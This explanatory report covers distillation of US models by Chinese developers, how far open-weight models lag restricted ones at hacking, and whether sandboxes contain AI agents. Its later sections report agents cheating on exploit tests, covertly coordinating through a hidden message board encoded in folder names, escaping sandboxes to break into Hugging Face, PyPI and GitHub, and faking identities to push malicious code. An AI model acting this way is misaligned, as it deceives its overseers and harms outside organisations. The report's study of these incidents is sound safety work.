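In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. In his memo, he promised that the government would share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

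On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew.

The US government has been slower to punish anyone. It nearly put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid inflaming tensions, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). By mid-October it had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

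The law is also poorly suited to preventing distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and in June US export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). AI companies' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to build competing models, but Lambert notes that companies had never enforced this against smaller developers. An American company would also struggle to enforce a contract against a customer in China who signed up under a false name.

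### How much does distillation help a rival?

The three US agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop their models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic attributes the companies' progress "in significant part" to distillation. Anthropic also supports limits on chip exports to China, and it is easier to argue that those limits work if Chinese companies are catching up by copying rather than by inventing better methods. Anthropic's claim may still be true, but its interest in the policy is a reason to look for other evidence.

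In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. Epoch doubts that these companies can invent better methods much faster than richer rivals, or gain enough by imitating published ideas. It finds distillation the most convincing of the three explanations.

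The best evidence comes from DeepSeek's experiments with its own model, R1, whose answers it used to train smaller models. These did far better than their size would suggest. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a set of maths problems, where R1 scored 97.3%, and 62.1% on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. But one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on the science questions. The reduction in computing ranged from several-fold on the science test to more than a hundredfold on the maths test.

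DeepSeek had full access to R1, including its reasoning, so these experiments probably overstate what a company could do with another company's API. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on popular tests and less well elsewhere. Its "weak" guess is that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing several times smaller, but doesn't remove it. If "several" means four, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing would perform as though it had 40%.

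Based on the February numbers, Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have noticeably affected its next model. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150–400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax, and that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, Olmo 3 used a dataset of about 20 billion tokens for the same stage of training. His judgement on DeepSeek may not apply to its later campaign, which produced about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks.

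He still doubts that distillation is crucial, because companies now train their best models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The model has to make these attempts itself, which takes a lot of computing, and another model's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning.

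This is a good argument against the idea that Chinese companies simply copy. But it understates what they can get from Claude, which can also supply training tasks and grade another model's attempts at them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. The model being trained still has to attempt the tasks itself, but good tasks and grading can save its developer a lot of work.

The timing of some releases also suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it matched leading models such as Claude Fable 5, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026). People immediately accused Moonshot of distillation. But Fable 5 had come out only in June, so Moonshot had little time to train on its answers, though it could have used earlier versions of Claude. According to the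 Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), even Kratsios's memo accepted that distillers can't reproduce the full abilities of the original models.

### Can companies make copying harder?

Epoch AI points out that a company could stop most distillation by keeping its best models to itself or offering them only to selected customers. Lambert thinks no leading company will give up its API soon, because selling access is too important to its business. So companies have tried to make each account less useful to a copier.

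In October 2026 Anthropic described several new safeguards. One stops customers from editing the history of a conversation, a trick that helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning. According to EconoTimes, early results suggested that the safeguards left distillers with 90–99% less data while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of requests.

Cutting the number of tokens a distiller can collect by 99% rather than 90% could matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90% cut would leave a similar campaign with 10 billion tokens, still more than enough, but a 99% cut would leave only 1 billion. Distillers may respond by opening more accounts or turning to another company's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reportedly begun sharing information about distillation through an industry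 group, which should make it harder to switch between their models.

The safeguards may be slowing at least one company. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. An anonymous source blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.AI relied on American models enough that losing access to them helped delay the release.

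Computing power may be the tighter constraint. A US rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The same source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs as well as models about three times its size.

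## How soon do freely downloadable models match the restricted ones?

Z.AI's missed deadline matters even to people who never use its models, because each month that an open-weight model is late keeps the restrictions on a closed one useful for another month. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and much of that spread comes from differences in what people measure.

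### Measuring the lag

The simplest method is to count the days between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it was 93 days.

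Other releases were further behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, by 175. These figures show no steady trend, and each depends partly on luck, since a model can come out just before or just after a rival.

Epoch AI averages the lag over many days to reduce the effect of luck. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. In October 2025, it reported that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. The gap was about 7 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, it reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points since January.

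The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch resampled its data at random and recalculated every model's score each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, it counted as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

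The increase from three months to four is also weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the 2026 gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the earlier figure.

All these lags apply to people who can run a very large model. A person with one home computer has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips matched the leading models within a year or less.

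### How far behind are they at hacking?

An average across many subjects is a poor guide to hacking, the ability that made Anthropic withhold Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured hacking separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared models on two kinds of test.

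One test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of experience in cybersecurity. The other was a "cyber range", a simulated network where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's main example has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It got only as far on the range as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow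 a long plan.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in hacking ability is at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can write exploits. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview had made a major advance in writing exploits. So the lag could have grown since AISI's test because closed models jumped ahead, even if open-weight models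 did not slow down.

### Why the estimates differ

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability but much further behind at hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious way to exploit a flaw is to make the target run any code the attacker likes. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

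The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, the model would have learned little about hacking from them, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. A closed model's safeguards would then both stop individual misusers and delay downloadable models from matching the abilities those safeguards restrict. But a developer can also teach its model to hack without using another company's model, as Z.AI did by having GLM-5.3 practise in controlled environments.

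Developers can also train models to do well on public benchmarks. In 2026, open-weight models have been roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, compared with four to six months on public ones. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks, and warns that its own four-month figure may therefore be too low. Some of the difference may also come from how testers run private benchmarks. To keep the questions away from a Chinese developer, they often use another company's copy of the model, and a badly configured copy can do worse than the original.

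Whether GLM-5.3 lags behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both models. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack.

Published estimates can also miss models that the public can't use. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, and Epoch counts only those with enough public results. If an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview had appeared on 28 August 2026, it would have come 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, but only 80 days after the company released Fable 5, a public model, on 9 June. The longer figure is the right measure of how long Anthropic's restriction lasted, though it leaves out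 any time Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

### When did an open-weight model match Mythos Preview?

Counting forward from 7 April gives very different dates, depending on the estimate:

| Estimate | Lag | Date for an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months | 7 July 2026 |
| General ability, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | 7 August or 7 October 2026 |
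| Hacking, AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| Hacking, Barry, October 2026 | 6–7 months | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | 7 December 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

AISI cautioned in July that its figure might not hold this time. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and it could not tell whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

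Kimi K3, which came out in July, did not match the best closed models on AISI's 32-step cyberattack range. It completed 17 steps on average, while they completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. Z.AI announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which puts their release around 28 August, nearly five months after the Mythos announcement. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, said that models about as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the two as close but not equal. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits if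 customers think open-weight models are dangerous, but it was also admitting that its own head start had run out.

On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, or late March to late April. Mythos Preview dates from that period, so the estimate doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 matched it or fell just short.

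The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

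K3.1 Pro's weights came out just under seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and about five months after Mythos 5, so an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview took five to seven months to arrive. This fits the estimates for hacking, but the three-month estimate for general ability was too short. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 five days after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Restricting any one model works only until an open-weight equal arrives, but an operator that keeps releasing better restricted models can stay several months ahead.

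### The Firefox study

Epoch AI tested what someone with modest resources could do with GLM-5.3 during the "patch gap", the period when a software maker has published a security fix but has not yet sent it to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build a working attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using about $1,000 of computing for each.

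That price leaves out the preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic environment. They spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome, but those attacks failed.

### What did defenders do with the delay?

A delay before downloadable models catch up only prevents harm if people use it to prepare, as Mozilla did. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times its usual monthly rate.

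The restricted model accounts for only part of Mozilla's results. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so the main gain was speed. Mozilla had also started scanning its code in February with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and better techniques for steering and combining them.

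All six Firefox versions in Epoch's study came out after hundreds of old bugs had been removed. Removing them made Firefox safer, but Mozilla was still publishing some fixes before users received them. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Ament and colleagues think even weekly updates may be too slow, and recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

Some defenders also had much less time than others. The first Glasswing partners had about 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The operators of power, water and healthcare systems that Anthropic invited on 2 June had at most 87 days, because they first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Organisations outside the programme had to depend on their software suppliers, on public models or on OpenAI's scheme for verified users.

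Defenders also need time to deploy a fix after they find a bug. Suppose that the maker of a hospital's infusion pumps publishes a fix in July. The hospital has to test it and find a time when it can take the pumps out of use, so half of them may still run the old software in September. Meanwhile, an attacker can use the published fix to locate the bug. The software developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks the industry can find and fix its vulnerabilities in the time left, and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes."

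Governments could use the delay before open-weight models catch up to write rules for them, but there is less sign that they did. The White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it reportedly did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who doubts that distillation is crucial for Chinese developers, also doubts that the delay mattered much. In early October he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. By then the weights of GLM-5.3, which had crossed the same threshold, had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed.

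A run of critical vulnerabilities called "Black October" then hit widely used software, including GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He now expects a period of expensive, difficult work for the software industry, not a collapse of public infrastructure. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit the right web page.

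His original argument has a gap, because a quiet September could have several explanations. Open-weight models of this kind might do little harm. But GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent nearly five months fixing bugs with the help of Mythos Preview and other models, so the delay might have worked. Criminals may also need more than a month to make good use of a new tool. The opposite claim, that an April release would have been a disaster, is just as hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay.

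### Why nobody can recall the weights

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the delay, because the developer can't take back the copies or control how people use them. People who download a model may not need to remove its safety training to get past its refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times.

Discovering a problem late is especially harmful when a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. CAISI published its assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on 17 September and Anthropic published its own on 29 September, roughly three and five weeks after the weights came out. Anthropic found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests.

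Outside testers can sometimes report before a model's weights are released. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and published their assessment on 23 July. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, so it had time to postpone, but it went ahead. K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, so the decision was easier to defend than it would have been for K3.1 Pro.

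Honest customers also benefit from this permanence. A clinic that builds its record-keeping around a hosted model has to adapt whenever the operator changes or retires the model, and could lose access. If the clinic downloads an open-weight model instead, it can keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

### Why developers publish weights, and why some hold back

Customers have other reasons to want open-weight models. AISI notes that customers can run them privately, adapt them to specific tasks and pay only for the computing. This probably helps Chinese developers in particular. A European bank that wouldn't send its records to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Publishing the weights also helps a company that can't buy enough chips, because others supply the chips to run the model.

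Some people also see a public benefit in open models. Lambert thinks they provide balance in cybersecurity. After a break-in at Hugging Face, for example, closed models refused to help, and the company used GLM-5.2, an open model.

A developer can get many of the benefits of publishing weights without releasing the weights of its best model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 two days later as a closed model. In Epoch's data from May 2026, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it offers Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through hosted access.

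Alibaba, in China, has also published the weights of many of its Qwen models while keeping others closed. Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba had already kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025.

Moonshot and Z.AI still publish the weights of their leading models, but no longer always at launch. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of launch. It launched K3.1 Pro in October but held back the weights until 4 November. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, explicitly for safety work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.AI also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use.

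A delay of a few weeks also lets a developer sell access to a model that nobody else can offer. Chinese developers will have more to gain from keeping their models closed as those models get closer to the best American ones.

If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would nearly double. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Restrictions on closed American models would then remain effective for longer, but that would depend on the Chinese developers rather than the operators of the closed models.

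## Does cutting a model off from the internet contain it?

Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides which networks it can reach. Before a model's release, the developer decides, but nobody yet knows exactly what the model can do. Developers therefore test new models in sandboxes meant to contain any dangerous behaviour. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked real people or organisations over the internet. None of their sandboxes had an air gap. An air gap would have stopped these attacks, but air gaps also have weaknesses, which were known long before anyone built such models.

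### How attackers cross air gaps

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. The attackers, who most experts believe were the US and Israel, infected outside companies that probably worked on the plant. The worm copied itself onto USB sticks, and someone eventually carried it inside. There it searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers, changed the speed of the centrifuges and showed the operators normal readings.

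The air gap made this attack very difficult. The attackers couldn't count on controlling the worm once it was inside, so they had to build in everything it would need, including detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. They also used four previously unknown flaws in Windows, which few groups could have managed in 2010.

In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious tools made over about 15 years to attack air-gapped networks. All 17 relied on people carrying USB drives to move data across the gap. Laboratory researchers have shown that an isolated computer can also leak data through sound or radio waves, but ESET found no case of an attacker doing this. Ordinary malware is far more common, which suggests that air gaps deter most attackers, though attacks on isolated networks are also less likely to be discovered.

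### The argument about an AI in a box

Philosophers and computer scientists have also asked whether an air gap could keep a dangerous AI from escaping. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be potentially dangerous.

The main difficulty is that an oracle has to communicate to be useful. If an engineer copies a program written by an isolated system onto a USB stick and runs it elsewhere, any hidden flaw in the program crosses the air gap, much as Stuxnet did. Even without a network connection, the system might also persuade the engineer to do something unwise.

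Limiting how much information a model can send out makes the system safer but less useful. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one drug candidate out of about a million (2²⁰), but too few for the model to smuggle out much of a program. A program of 10,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, carries about 3.2 million bits, and a reviewer could easily miss something in it.

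A system can also communicate in ways its designers never intended. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking its user's data. He pointed out that a program could signal to another by locking and unlocking a shared file. Anything two programs can both affect and observe may serve as a channel.

Armstrong and his co-authors worried that an AI far more intelligent than people might persuade someone to let it out. The models of 2026 didn't need to persuade anyone, because their sandboxes had connections to the outside.

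### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes how agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) got out of the company's sandboxes. OpenAI had turned off internet access for many tasks, but the agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal package store. The store downloaded packages over its own internet connection. The sandbox therefore always had a path to the internet, and OpenAI relied on the store to let only packages through.

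The dates below come from that account and from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the store, then began leaving each other notes in it | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test but advised that it needn't stop |
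| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took the store offline, cancelled credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got back online through a different flaw and started a new message board | – |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face passwords and broke into its systems | – |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's own machines | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and traced the Hugging Face break-in to its models |

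OpenAI took eight weeks from the first unintended internet access to understand what its models were doing. The repair in early July lasted about a day after testing resumed. It closed the routes that the security team had found, but sandboxes could still reach a service with internet access. The people leading the response also didn't know about the message board, though colleagues had seen signs of it in May and June. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

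Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

### Why did the agents attack?

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

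OpenAI let outside investigators from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant all of these agents to work alone. After the early July repair, the agents wrote their messages in the names of folders in the package store, the kind of channel Lampson had in mind.

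Most of the agents had already worked out their flags by cheating. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scoring system would check how they got the flags. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. A human intruder might have given up or made a mistake that exposed them, but an agent can easily keep trying, and in this case hundreds of agents were sharing what they learned.

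### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations across six runs. A partner company, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

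In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database of several hundred rows. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

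Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access because a human attacker would have it. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

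In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had given them for downloading tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox itself. This wasn't an escape, although *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as one, along with two further OpenAI incidents. In one of those, a model broke into a real website.

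Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The challenge was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it look impossible without going out of bounds. The runs also affected each other, because one agent left public instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

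METR (2026), however, reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### Bad configuration, greater ability or bad behaviour?

The three cases look alike in headlines, but they had different causes.

| Tester | How the models got online | Skill this required | What they did once online |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke through a package store that had an internet connection | High, including the use of previously unknown flaws | Many wrote that the attack was out of bounds but joined in anyway |
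| Anthropic (first three incidents) | Used a connection left open by mistake | Almost none | Two models carried on despite signs that the targets were real, and one stopped |
| AISI | Used a connection provided for the test | None | Tried to deceive people and plant malicious code |

Misconfiguration best explains how Anthropic's models got out of their sandboxes. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended.

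OpenAI's case is harder to classify. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Horatau blames poor design. He points out that every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared service with network access, and that engineers design modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, on the assumption that attackers will eventually break them. He is right about the design, but the models still had to find several unknown flaws in commercial software, and a less able model would probably have stayed inside the same sandbox. An unchanged design can therefore become unsafe as models become more capable. AISI similarly admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

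Neither explanation accounts for what the models did once they were online. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was simulated. When Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack, with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

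In a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

Instructions can also change behaviour a lot. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Testers leave these out to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous.

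Better behaviour would have prevented the attacks on outsiders in all three cases, and so would having no route to the internet. But before a test begins, an operator can currently check for such a route much more reliably than it can check how a model will behave. Anthropic's pre-release tests showed no sign that Mythos 5 would act this way.

### What would a real air gap have changed?

An air gap would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, PyPI or GitHub. It would have protected OpenAI's own systems less. The agents could still have shared notes with each other, cheated on their tests and taken over any machines on the same side of the gap.

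An air gap would also have been expensive, because it would have to enclose both the sandbox, where the model's commands run, and the much larger computers that usually run the model itself. The two have to exchange text constantly. OpenAI could build this in its own data centre by setting hardware aside. An outside tester that reaches a closed model through an API would need a copy of the weights. The developer would have to hand over its most valuable file or make the testers work inside its building, where they would depend more on the company they were meant to check.

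Someone would also have to carry software in and results out, and malware has crossed air gaps this way for years. The test would be less realistic too, because a model that fails at an attack offline might succeed once it can look up documentation and download tools. A developer that relied on the offline result could release the model with safeguards that were too weak.

As an easier middle option, OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages into a store with no outside connection and updated it by hand. The packages would sometimes have been out of date, and some tasks would have failed because the right package was missing, but agents that took over the store could not have reached the internet from it.

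### The promised repairs

OpenAI removed the package store from these research sandboxes. It is also limiting outgoing connections to a list of approved destinations. High-risk work will have no direct or indirect internet access, except through a tightly controlled service that supplies stored copies of web material when a task needs it. Two separate layers of network controls will enforce this, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines.

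Two layers are much better than one, but they have to withstand very many attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each layer and that the layers fail independently. A single agent then gets out one time in 10,000. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000, the chance that at least one would get out is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, and an agent that got out could tell the others how.

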